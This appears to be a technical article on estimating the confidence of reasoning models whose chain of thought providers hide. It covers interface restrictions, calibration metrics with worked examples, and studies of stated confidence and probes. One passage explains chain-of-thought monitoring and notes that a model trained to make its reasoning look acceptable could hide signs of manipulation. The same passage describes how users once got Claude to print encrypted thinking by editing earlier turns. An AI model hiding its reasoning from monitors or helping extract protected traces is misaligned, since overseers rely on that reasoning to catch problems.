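# Estimating the confidence of reasoning models whose chain of thought is hidden

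## What a reasoning model's interface hides and what it leaves visible

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In the chain of thought, the model splits the problem into parts, tries an approach, checks intermediate results and drops approaches that fail. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. The full text of the chain of thought is called the reasoning trace. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a trace can be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long, depending on the problem. A run is one complete execution of the model on a question, including both the trace and the answer.

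Most users of the strongest models never see the trace. They send a question to a programming interface (an API) and get back an answer that reads much the same whether it is right or wrong. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reasoning model was asked what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned Richard Serra to make a splash piece. The model wrote that the two men were early contemporaries, inferred a likely date from Serra's birth year and early career, and answered 1961. The right answer is 1969. Someone who receives only "1961" cannot tell whether the model had learned the date or inferred it. The model was also asked for its confidence and gave 75%, which is too high for a guess but still somewhat useful, because a user who checked every answer below 90% would have caught the error.

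This is why people outside the company want a probability that an answer is right. They can use it to decide which answers to accept, check by hand or throw away. How they can get it depends on what the interface returns.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

The table is current as of the start of December 2026, and entries give a more specific date or model where needed. The last column covers open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them. A reasoning summary is a shortened account of the trace. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token it produced. Temperature sets how randomly the model chooses each token, and reasoning effort is a setting or token budget that controls how long the model reasons.

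| | OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra, Dec 2026) | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2, Dec 2026) | Google (Gemini 3 and 4, Dec 2026) | Open weights, own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | no | no | no | yes |
| Summary | on request | on request | on request | unnecessary |
| Log-probabilities | no on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol (late 2026) | none documented | no on Gemini 3 (second half of 2026) | yes |
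| Reasoning-token count | yes | within the total of output tokens | yes | yes |
| Temperature | no on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol (late 2026) | no | deprecated since July 21, 2026 | yes |
| Several answers | repeat the request | repeat the request | repeat the request; one answer each on Gemini 3 | yes |
| Reasoning effort | yes, but never off | yes, but never off | low, medium or high on Gemini 4 Argon | some models only |

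OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hide the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's interface can return the reasoning tokens in encrypted form, so that a later request can continue from them, but the user cannot read them. Anthropic's newer models also return an encrypted copy, and according to the company's developer guide, *Thinking*, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. A user who asks for a summary gets one written by a different model, and on Claude Fable 5.2 the default is an empty field. According to Google, Gemini 3 and 2.5 generate full thoughts, but the interface returns only a summary. The panel in Agent Studio, the company's web console, also shows summaries, according to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, although the same guide mentions inspecting the "full thinking process" there.

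Log-probabilities are the greater loss for estimating confidence, since they show how likely the model considered each token. Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's open-source tool for testing models. *Reasoning*, a page of its documentation, reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reject requests for log-probabilities at every effort level. Some other OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Luna, accept these requests only when the user switches reasoning off, so log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoned answers. GPT-6.2 Astra does not allow even that, because its reasoning cannot be switched off.

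In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether the disappearance of log-probabilities was a bug. The reply was that the change was intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return them, but it gave no reason. Users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, had seen requests that worked one day fail the next. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities when J_Kvt wrote, but since September 18, 2026 Google has limited the 2.5 models to existing users.

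Providers have also restricted control over sampling. At a temperature near zero, a model almost always picks the most likely next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often. Anthropic now rejects any non-default temperature on its newer models, and from the API version of October 21, 2026, it rejects the parameter at any value on every model. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts the parameter but ignores it, according to a blog post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, who cites Google's migration guide. This is worse for an experimenter than an error message, because the request succeeds and a study meant to compare answers at several temperatures may be comparing answers generated at the same setting.

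Users can still run the same question many times. Gemini 3 models do not return several candidate answers to one request, as a user complained in *Massive Regression*, another forum thread, but separate requests still work. They cost more because each one sends the prompt again. The answers can still differ between runs because the providers' default settings leave some randomness, as Google Cloud warns its customers. But outside users can no longer choose how much the runs differ.

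Effort is the one control that all three companies still offer, but it does not fix how much a model reasons. Anthropic calls it soft guidance. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the setting is a ceiling, as UK AISI notes, and the models may use no reasoning tokens on an easy prompt, even at high effort. A user therefore needs the token count to tell how much reasoning took place. OpenAI and Google list reasoning tokens separately. Anthropic bills them as part of the output, so a user can estimate them roughly by subtracting the length of the visible answer from the total.

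Anyone who runs an open-weight model has access to its trace, the probability of every token and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally at each step. Inspect, for example, automatically picks up the whole trace when a model writes it between think tags. The only gap in the table's last column is effort, because not every open-weight model has adjustable levels. Much of the research on confidence uses open-weight models because of this access, but the results need care because a method that works well on them may lack the data it needs on a closed model.

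According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking output, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Later Claude models return only a summary, and only if the user asks for it. These changes, along with those to log-probabilities and temperature, mean that some experiments from 2024 and 2025 relied on access that the successors of the same models no longer give.

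### Why the providers hide the trace

OpenAI set the pattern in September 2024 by hiding the chain of thought of o1, its first reasoning model. In the announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the company said that it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the chain of thought. If the chain of thought is legible and faithful to how the model reaches its answer, developers can read it for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. But they can rely on it only if they have not trained it to look acceptable, because a model could then learn to leave those signs out. OpenAI chose not to train the chain of thought this way, and kept it private because it might contain things the company did not want customers to see.

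That is a reasonable argument for hiding text from customers. It does not explain why anyone should withhold log-probabilities.

By 2026, providers explained in their documentation that they hid reasoning to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page on a change to its interface, gives the fullest account. According to Anthropic, illicit distillation campaigns run on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts, and their main target is reasoning. A model trained this way can gain the capabilities of the original without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic therefore encrypts the thinking, but users could still get Claude to decrypt a block and print it by editing the conversation that came before it. The interface now checks whether the earlier conversation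 has changed. OpenAI's interface discards stored reasoning when a user moves to a less capable model or a different organisation, which OpenAI describes as one of its safeguards against distillation.

Anthropic also mentions privacy, since thinking blocks can contain private information. On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so a leaked transcript does not reveal the reasoning.

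Safety and commercial interest are both reasons to hide reasoning traces, and it is hard to say how much each contributes. A trace good enough to judge an answer by is probably also good enough to train a competitor on, and the provider cannot easily tell which use a customer intends. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer is not a reliable workaround. Anthropic warns that on Claude Fable 5.2 and several other models, the interface may refuse such a request and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction". The traces seem unlikely to come back, since a stronger model is a more attractive target for copying.

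### Which methods this rules out

Researchers sort methods for estimating confidence by the access they need. White-box methods use a model's internal outputs, while black-box methods use only what the interface returns, without weights, activations or token probabilities. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) note that most commercial interfaces don't provide white-box signals. For the same reason, Mei and colleagues asked models for their confidence instead.

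The simplest white-box method takes the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer, adds them up and converts the sum back into a probability. With a reasoning model this would be less informative than it sounds, even if the provider returned the numbers. Write q for the question, r for a trace and a for an answer. The probability that the model gives answer a, over all the traces it might have written, is

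P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

The answer tokens of a single run supply only the last factor, P(a | q, r), which is the probability of the answer given the trace the model wrote. If the trace ends by settling on 1961, the probability of then answering "1961" is close to one, even if the reasoning was weak. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning text on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last words of a chain of thought tended to be closest in meaning to the option the model was about to pick, whether or not that option was correct. Learning about P(a | q) requires running the model again to get a different trace, but it doesn't require log-probabilities. Even P(a | q) is only the probability that the model gives an answer, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

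Token probabilities also have an older problem. Mei and colleagues point out that these probabilities can match accuracy well after pre-training, but that reinforcement learning from human feedback then makes the match worse. They attribute this to the training objective, which is not a proper scoring rule (one on which a forecaster does best by reporting its true probability). Outsiders who can't see token probabilities have therefore lost a useful signal, but a less useful one than the word "probability" suggests.

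Researchers also cannot use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be right. Without the weights, they cannot obtain the activations. They also cannot use methods that score the steps of a trace when those steps are hidden. The main example is a process reward model, a second model that grades each reasoning step. It needs step-by-step labels for training and the steps themselves as input when it is used.

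A method labelled "black-box" may still need the text of the reasoning. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues cut a written chain of thought into overlapping windows of 30 words, turn each window into a vector with an embedding model, and measure how close the next-to-last window lies to each candidate answer. The method needs no log-probabilities or activations, and they tested it on two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they had the models write out the chain of thought as ordinary visible output. They used a temperature of 0.7, which Anthropic's interface accepts on Sonnet 4.6 only with thinking switched off, so their Claude results are evidence about a closed model whose reasoning is visible. Testing a method on a closed model therefore doesn't establish that it works when the reasoning is hidden.

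Despite all of these restrictions, a user can get two measures of confidence from any interface that returns text. Stated confidence is the probability of being right that the model reports, in words or numbers, when asked. The agreement score is the share of runs that give the most common answer when the user runs the question several times. A user can also combine the two in a weighted average, or use side signals that depend more on the provider, such as the number of reasoning tokens, the summary and the wording of the answer.

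### How to tell whether a confidence score is any good

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if it ranks right answers above wrong ones. A user who calculates the expected loss from errors needs calibration. A user who only has time to check the twenty most doubtful answers in a batch needs discrimination, and for that a score from 0 to 1,000 would work as well as a probability.

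Suppose a model answers ten questions. It reports a confidence of 0.9 on six and gets five of those right. It reports 0.6 on the other four and gets one right, for a total of six right answers out of ten.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. With n answers in total and nₖ in group k,

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

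In the 0.9 group, accuracy is 5/6, or about 0.83, so the gap is about 0.07. In the 0.6 group, accuracy is 0.25 and the gap is 0.35. Weighting the gaps by group size gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.04 + 0.14 = 0.18. Most of the error comes from the four answers in the 0.6 group. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so a model that was underconfident by the same amounts would also score 0.18. It also depends on how the analyst groups the answers, because overconfidence and underconfidence within one wide group can cancel out.

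The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The five right answers at 0.9 add 0.01 each, and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, the right answer adds 0.16 and the three wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 2.10, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so reporting a probability other than the model's best estimate cannot improve its expected score.

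AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = (wins + ½ · ties) / (right answers × wrong answers)

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. Each of the five right answers at 0.9 scores higher than the three wrong answers at 0.6, which gives 15 wins. Those five also tie with the wrong answer at 0.9, and the right answer at 0.6 ties with the three wrong answers at 0.6, which gives 8 ties. Each tie counts as half a win, so the total is 15 + 4 = 19, and 19/24 is about 0.79. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

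Changing the numbers a little shows that one of these measures can improve while another does not. If the model had given 0.6 on all ten questions, its confidence would match its accuracy exactly, so its ECE would be zero. But its AUROC would be 0.5, because a constant score does not rank the answers, and its Brier score would be slightly worse, at 0.24. If someone who has seen the results instead replaces every 0.9 with 0.83 and every 0.6 with 0.25, the ECE again falls to zero, the Brier score improves to about 0.16, and the AUROC stays at 19/24 because the order of the answers is the same. A user who has some questions with known answers can make this kind of correction from outside the model. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because rescaling cannot separate answers that got the same score.

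ECE is especially easy to misread when accuracy is high. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and gives 95% confidence every time has an ECE of zero, even though it also gives 95% confidence to its five wrong answers. Mei and colleagues caution that high accuracy often masks overconfidence in this way. They evaluate confidence mainly by calibration error, whereas Boubnovski Martell and colleagues report the area under the curve, so the two sets of results cannot directly confirm or contradict each other.

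## How thinking before answering changes the confidence a model states

The easiest way to estimate whether an answer is right is to ask the model how confident it is, which takes one extra line in the prompt and no extra runs. The confidence the model states depends on the wording of the request and on what is in its context when it replies. It may also depend on how long the model has reasoned, which matters when the provider hides the reasoning.

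### How to ask for a number

The usual method is to ask the model for an answer and a confidence in a fixed format that a program can read. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked for a final answer in one brief sentence, followed by a percentage between 0 and 100. They also told the model to be honest and try not to overestimate its confidence. Dividing the percentage by 100 gives a score that a user can check for calibration and discrimination.

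Researchers were asking language models to state their confidence before reasoning models existed. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to write probabilities such as "61%", and how Tian and colleagues later got both numbers and phrases such as "highly likely" by prompting alone. Phrases must then be converted to probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) maps each hedge to a distribution of values and treats the result as a separate signal from a percentage given with the answer.

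Labelled classes are a compromise between the two. The prompt lists names such as "Almost certain", each with a range of probabilities, and the user replaces the chosen name with the midpoint of its range. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used both classes and numbers with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The classes gave an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, and a single digit from 0 to 9 gave 0.17 and 0.68. This is weak evidence for classes, because the two formats were tested on different questions and the digit prompt was much shorter. Classes also produce more ties, though a percentage scale avoids them only if the model uses more than a few of its values. Del and colleagues compared six prompt variants directly.

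### Asking in the same turn or a later one

If the user asks for the answer and the confidence in one message, the model states its confidence with its whole reasoning trace still in context. If the user waits for the answer and then asks "How confident are you?" in a second message, the trace may be gone, and the model has to judge its confidence from only the question and its visible answer.

OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 drop the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 models keep it. On models that support both behaviours, the reasoning.context setting selects between them, and the response shows which one applied. Keeping the reasoning works only if the new request has access to the stored items, through the previous response's identifier, a saved conversation or a full replay of the history. If someone pastes the old answer into a fresh request, the model doesn't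 have access to the reasoning behind it.

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus models from 4.5, Sonnet models from 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and all the Fable and Mythos models keep the thinking from earlier turns, while older models strip it. The user has to send the encrypted thinking blocks back unchanged, and they work even when their text field is empty. On the newest models, the confidence question should go in a new message at the end. If the user adds it to the system prompt instead, the earlier blocks no longer match the conversation, and the interface either rejects the request or drops the blocks. A user who puts the question to a cheaper Claude model to save money needs to check which blocks that model can read, because Anthropic drops unreadable blocks without an error, although the response lists them.

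Google's *Thought Signatures* describes a similar arrangement, in which Gemini 3.5 Flash and later models use their reasoning from all earlier turns if the user returns the encrypted signatures. Leaving out the signatures causes no error in a text conversation, so a user can lose the reasoning without noticing.

Asking for the model's confidence in a later turn also gives it a chance to reason again. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which do not let users switch reasoning off, may rework the problem before giving a number. That could improve the number, but it would then be a second assessment of the answer, and it costs more. Mei and colleagues tested a deliberate version of this, in which the model examines its own reasoning in a second pass. For a first measurement, asking in the same turn as the answer is safer because the reasoning is certain to be available to the model.

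### Two accounts of where the number comes from

Podolak and Verma describe two accounts of how a model produces its stated confidence. On the readout account, the model has an internal estimate of whether it is right, and it states that estimate. On the self-sampling account, the model has no reliable internal estimate, so it writes down alternatives as it reasons and bases its stated confidence on how much they vary.

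The accounts make different predictions. If the model reads out an estimate, its stated confidence should be informative even when it answers at once. If it summarises its own trace, the stated confidence should be close to useless without reasoning, and anyone who reads the trace should arrive at roughly the same number. Yoon and colleagues studied the role of the trace by removing parts of it, and Podolak and Verma varied its length.

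The study used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The 270 questions came from five sets: 99 school maths problems from GSM8K, 66 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 40 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 39 exam questions from MMLU with the answer options removed, and 26 competition problems from AIME 2024. Of these, 134 tested mathematical reasoning and about 126 tested recall of facts.

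The researchers controlled the length of the trace by giving the model a fixed budget of reasoning tokens. If the model tried to stop early, the program added the word "Wait," and made it continue. When the budget ran out, the program closed the trace, and the model had to give its answer and confidence. Users can't do this through an interface that hides the reasoning, where the nearest substitute is the effort setting.

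They compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If a share pₖ of the answers falls into group k, then

semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ · ln pₖ

Podolak and Verma drew ten short answers per question, without any reasoning, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group as the model's answer. The ten answers together used about as many tokens as one answer with 200 tokens of reasoning. High entropy across the groups means low confidence. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning, about 0.61 if seven answers are 1969 and three are 1961, and about 2.30 if all ten have different meanings.

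| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, facts | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, about 200 reasoning tokens | 223 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten short answers | 218 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

With 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC of stated confidence reached 0.80. Most of the change came from wrong answers, where average confidence fell to about 80%, which is still far too high. Average confidence in right answers stayed near 95%. Stated confidence came close to semantic entropy with 200 tokens of reasoning on factual questions, but needed 3,500 on maths.

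The results on factual questions are the best evidence that reasoning improves the stated confidence itself. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.53, but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84, which means the stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones much better.

Podolak and Verma then had GPT-4o-mini read each trace, list the answers it considered, turn them into a multiple-choice question, and predict which one DeepSeek would give. They used the entropy of this prediction as the reader's uncertainty score. At about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.57. Podolak and Verma concluded that almost all of the confidence signal is in the trace and that the model has no internal estimate it can directly access.

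### Why these results do not rule out an internal estimate

Two scores can be equally good at ranking answers without carrying the same information. Suppose answers A and B are right and C and D are wrong. One score ranks them A, C, B, D from most to least confident, and another ranks them B, D, A, C. Each score puts the right answer higher in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.75, but their rank correlation is −0.6. Because the scores misrank different pairs, averaging the two rankings puts both A and B above C and D and raises the AUROC to 1.

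A correlation of 0.57 is much higher than that, and ties among round percentages probably lower it somewhat. The model could still be using a good deal of information that the reader did not have. A more direct test would be to add the reader's score to the model's and check whether AUROC rises, but Podolak and Verma do not report one.

Both prompts also helped the reader. DeepSeek's prompt told it to reason about its confidence as well as its answer, and the trace in the printed example says that its confidence is high. If an internal estimate produced that remark, the reader was copying the estimate from the trace, which the readout account would also predict. The reader's own prompt told it to add the correct answer to the list of options. This gave it an extra option when the trace never mentioned the correct answer, and DeepSeek got those cases wrong. The effect may be small, but it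 means the reader was not working from the trace alone.

The comparison with semantic entropy has a different problem, because the two methods were scored on different answers. Semantic entropy was used to predict whether the most common unreasoned answer was right, and only 37% of those were. Stated confidence was used to predict whether the reasoned answer was right, and 55% were at 200 tokens. On maths the gap was wider, at 25% against 56%. A model that has to answer a maths problem immediately will often produce scattered guesses, which are easy to flag. Reasoning fixes many of those errors, and the ones that remain may be harder to spot. The gap between 0.72 and 0.88 therefore doesn't show that one confidence signal is better than the other. On facts, where accuracy was closer, the scores were also close.

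Without reasoning, the AUROC was near chance (0.56) on all the questions together, but higher within facts (0.66) and within maths (0.59). A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the overall figure was lower because, in pairs of one factual and one mathematical answer, the stated confidence ranked the right answer higher only about half the time. The stated confidence was therefore a poor way to compare answers across the two kinds of question, but on facts it gave some indication of which answers were right, even before the model wrote any reasoning.

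### What the model's activations show

Probes on a model's activations test for an internal estimate more directly. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained them on six open-weight models, including the DeepSeek model that Podolak and Verma used. They recorded the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Let μ₁ be the average activation vector for questions the model went on to answer correctly, μ₀ the average for those it got wrong, and μ the midpoint between them. A new question with activations h then gets the score

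score(h) = (h − μ) · (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

This measures how far the activations lie towards the "right" side. The probes were trained on TriviaQA and tested on other questions. They beat both stated confidence and classifiers given only the question text, by 5 to 18 AUROC points on questions about which country a city is in and by 10 to 22 points on questions about famous people's birth years. On GSM8K, the probes did little better than chance, and no other method did well either.

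This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model has no estimate until it reasons. The probes' failure on GSM8K may mean that a model cannot predict whether it will solve a maths problem, or only that what the probes learned from trivia does not transfer to maths. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) suggests that a probe can predict success on some harder tasks if it is trained on the same kind of task. Before the model wrote any code, the paper's probe predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for predictions from prompt length.

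A probe may be detecting hard questions rather than the model's view of its own chances. On TriviaQA itself, a classifier that saw only the question text did slightly better than the probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model 48 tokens into its reasoning, using only traces that had not yet stated an answer. A probe on the model's activations predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758, but surface features did about as well across questions. However, some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question, which the question's difficulty cannot explain.

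Kumaran and colleagues tested whether information in a model's activations affects the confidence it states. They gave Gemma a question and its own short answer, then asked for its confidence, with no reasoning in between. At the line break just after the answer, they replaced the activations with those from a question on which Gemma had been unsure. Its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping in activations from another confident case had no such effect, and neither did a swap one token later.

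The position matters because a language model processes text from left to right, and the request for a confidence rating comes after the line break. The model must therefore have formed the estimate without being prompted for it. The estimate also reflected more than the token probabilities, since activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on log-probabilities together explained 10%.

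Kumaran and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Swapping activations at the position after the answer again changed the stated confidence. But disrupting that position alone had little visible effect, because information about confidence was also spread over the tokens of the trace. These results look like a mixture of the two accounts, in which the model has an internal estimate and the reasoning feeds into it.

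Podolak and Verma are therefore probably right that reasoning makes stated confidence more useful, but probably wrong that there is no confidence information to read out without reasoning. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls the problem a readout failure, citing probes by Cacioli that reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. An outsider can't use any of these probes. But a poor stated number does not prove that the model had no better information, so asking differently may still elicit it.

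### Confidence before thinking and after it

A model can give a number before it reasons or afterwards, and the two numbers answer different questions. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, define them as follows, where x is the question, z the trace and a the answer:

before thinking: P(right | x)

after thinking: P(right | x, z, a)

Suppose a model solves a problem in 24 of 32 runs. Before thinking, the best confidence to state is 0.75 in every run, because success in a particular run can't yet be predicted. After thinking, confidence should be close to 1 in the 24 successful runs and close to 0 in the other eight, if the model can distinguish them. Averaged over many runs, confidence after thinking should equal confidence before thinking. If it reliably drops, the initial confidence was too high.

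The distinction also helps explain a puzzle that Podolak and Verma take from earlier work, in which a model gives answer A with 100% confidence in one run and answer B with 95% confidence in the next. The two numbers depend on different traces, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but a calibrated model would rarely produce such a pair.

CALIBER trains a model to state two confidence numbers in each response. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each question 32 times. The first number earns more reward the closer it is to the share of those answers that are correct. The second earns more the closer it is to 1 if the answer in that response is correct, or to 0 if it is wrong. Both rewards use squared distance. The method also rewards correct answers, because otherwise a model could score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

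Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on maths problems with numerical answers, and scored the confidence stated after thinking. On held-out problems, training reduced the 7B model's ECE from 0.208 to 0.028 and raised its AUROC from 0.644 to 0.806. The best method that used a single confidence number had an ECE of 0.059. For the 30B model, CALIBER's ECE was 0.022, but a version that asked for confidence only before thinking had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508. That version gave nearly the same confidence every time, which shows that a model can have a low ECE while barely separating right answers from wrong ones. These results somewhat overstate every method's performance, because the researchers used the same held-out problems to choose which checkpoint to report.

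The table gives the average confidence on questions that CALIBER's models got right and wrong. SimpleQA and TriviaQA were not part of the training.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Before thinking: right / wrong | After thinking: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 7B | 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.55 |
| Maths | 30B | 0.82 | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.81 / 0.54 |
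| TriviaQA | 30B | 0.57 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.53 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.05 | 0.43 / 0.37 | 0.47 / 0.34 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 0.05 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.53 / 0.44 |

Thinking widened the gap in stated confidence between right and wrong answers in every row. The 7B model already showed a clear gap on maths and trivia before it had written any trace. Its confidence could not have been a summary of alternatives it had yet to produce, so a model can, at least with training, state something useful about its chances in advance. The 30B model's confidence before thinking was hardly useful, at about 0.9 on everything, including SimpleQA, where it got one answer in twenty right. After thinking, its confidence was much better on maths but still averaged about 0.45 on SimpleQA.

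To test whether each number needs its own target, Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, training the first number on the result of the single run and the second on the share of right runs. On the three sets of questions outside the training data, the swapped version had a higher ECE at both sizes, for example 0.128 against 0.082 on TriviaQA with the 7B model. On maths, the swapped 7B model was slightly better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028. The gaps were larger at 30B, except on SimpleQA, but the swapped 30B model spent 400 of its 500 training steps in a warm-up stage, compared with 100 for the 30B CALIBER model, so some of the difference may come from the schedule rather than the targets.

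Only someone with the weights can train a model this way, but the distinction between confidence before and after thinking applies to closed models too. A user needs the earlier estimate to decide whether to send the model a question, and the later one to decide whether to accept its answer. The earlier estimate is difficult to get when the reasoning is hidden. Having the model state its confidence before its answer does not help if it has already finished its hidden reasoning by then. If a separate request asks only for the chance of success, the model may still solve the problem first, and the reasoning-token count is the only hint that it did. Some closed models still let the user switch thinking off, including, according to Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below. With thinking off, the user can get a real estimate in advance. Podolak and Verma, Kumaran and colleagues, and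 Finlay and colleagues all studied models whose weights they had, so their figures are no guide to how good that estimate would be.

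## Stated confidence in reasoning models and ordinary models compared

An ordinary model, trained to follow instructions but not to write long traces, usually gets fewer hard questions right than a reasoning model from the same family. This makes their stated confidence hard to compare, because ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence. A reasoning model can have a much lower ECE without being any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

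### How accuracy changes ECE

Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to every answer. If 40% of its answers are right, its ECE is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. If a later version gets 70% right and still gives 95% confidence every time, its ECE is 0.25. The AUROC is 0.5 both times, because a constant confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score also falls without any improvement in that separation. For a constant confidence c and accuracy a, it equals (c − a)² + a(1 − a), which drops from 0.54 to 0.27.

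When a model is overconfident in every group of answers, the absolute values in the ECE formula make no difference, and the formula reduces to

ECE = mean stated confidence − accuracy

Adding ECE to accuracy gives the mean stated confidence if the model is not underconfident in any group, and an upper limit on it otherwise. Published tables often leave out the mean confidence, so this sum helps readers see how much of a change in ECE came from accuracy alone.

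AUROC doesn't depend on accuracy in this way, but a high value can also mislead. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A score based only on the question's difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score would help a user decide which answers in a mixed batch to check, but it couldn't help them choose between two answers to the same question, because both would get the same score.

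### Factual questions, where accuracy is similar

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Three of the reasoning models (R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ) belong to the Qwen2.5 family. The others are GLM-Z1, EXAONE-Deep, and Qwen3 with thinking switched on. For Qwen3, the ordinary model is the same model with thinking switched off.

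Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions. The researchers chose them because reasoning barely improves accuracy on them, so a difference in ECE should come mostly from differences in stated confidence. The other four are the maths and non-maths parts of two multiple-choice exams, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. The researchers prompted each model to solve the question, assess its confidence, and pick one of ten labelled classes from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

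| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| OR1-Preview | 0.738 | 0.052 | 0.795 | 0.470 | 0.219 | 0.759 |
| GLM-4 | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |
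| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.749 | 0.511 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.763 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.743 |

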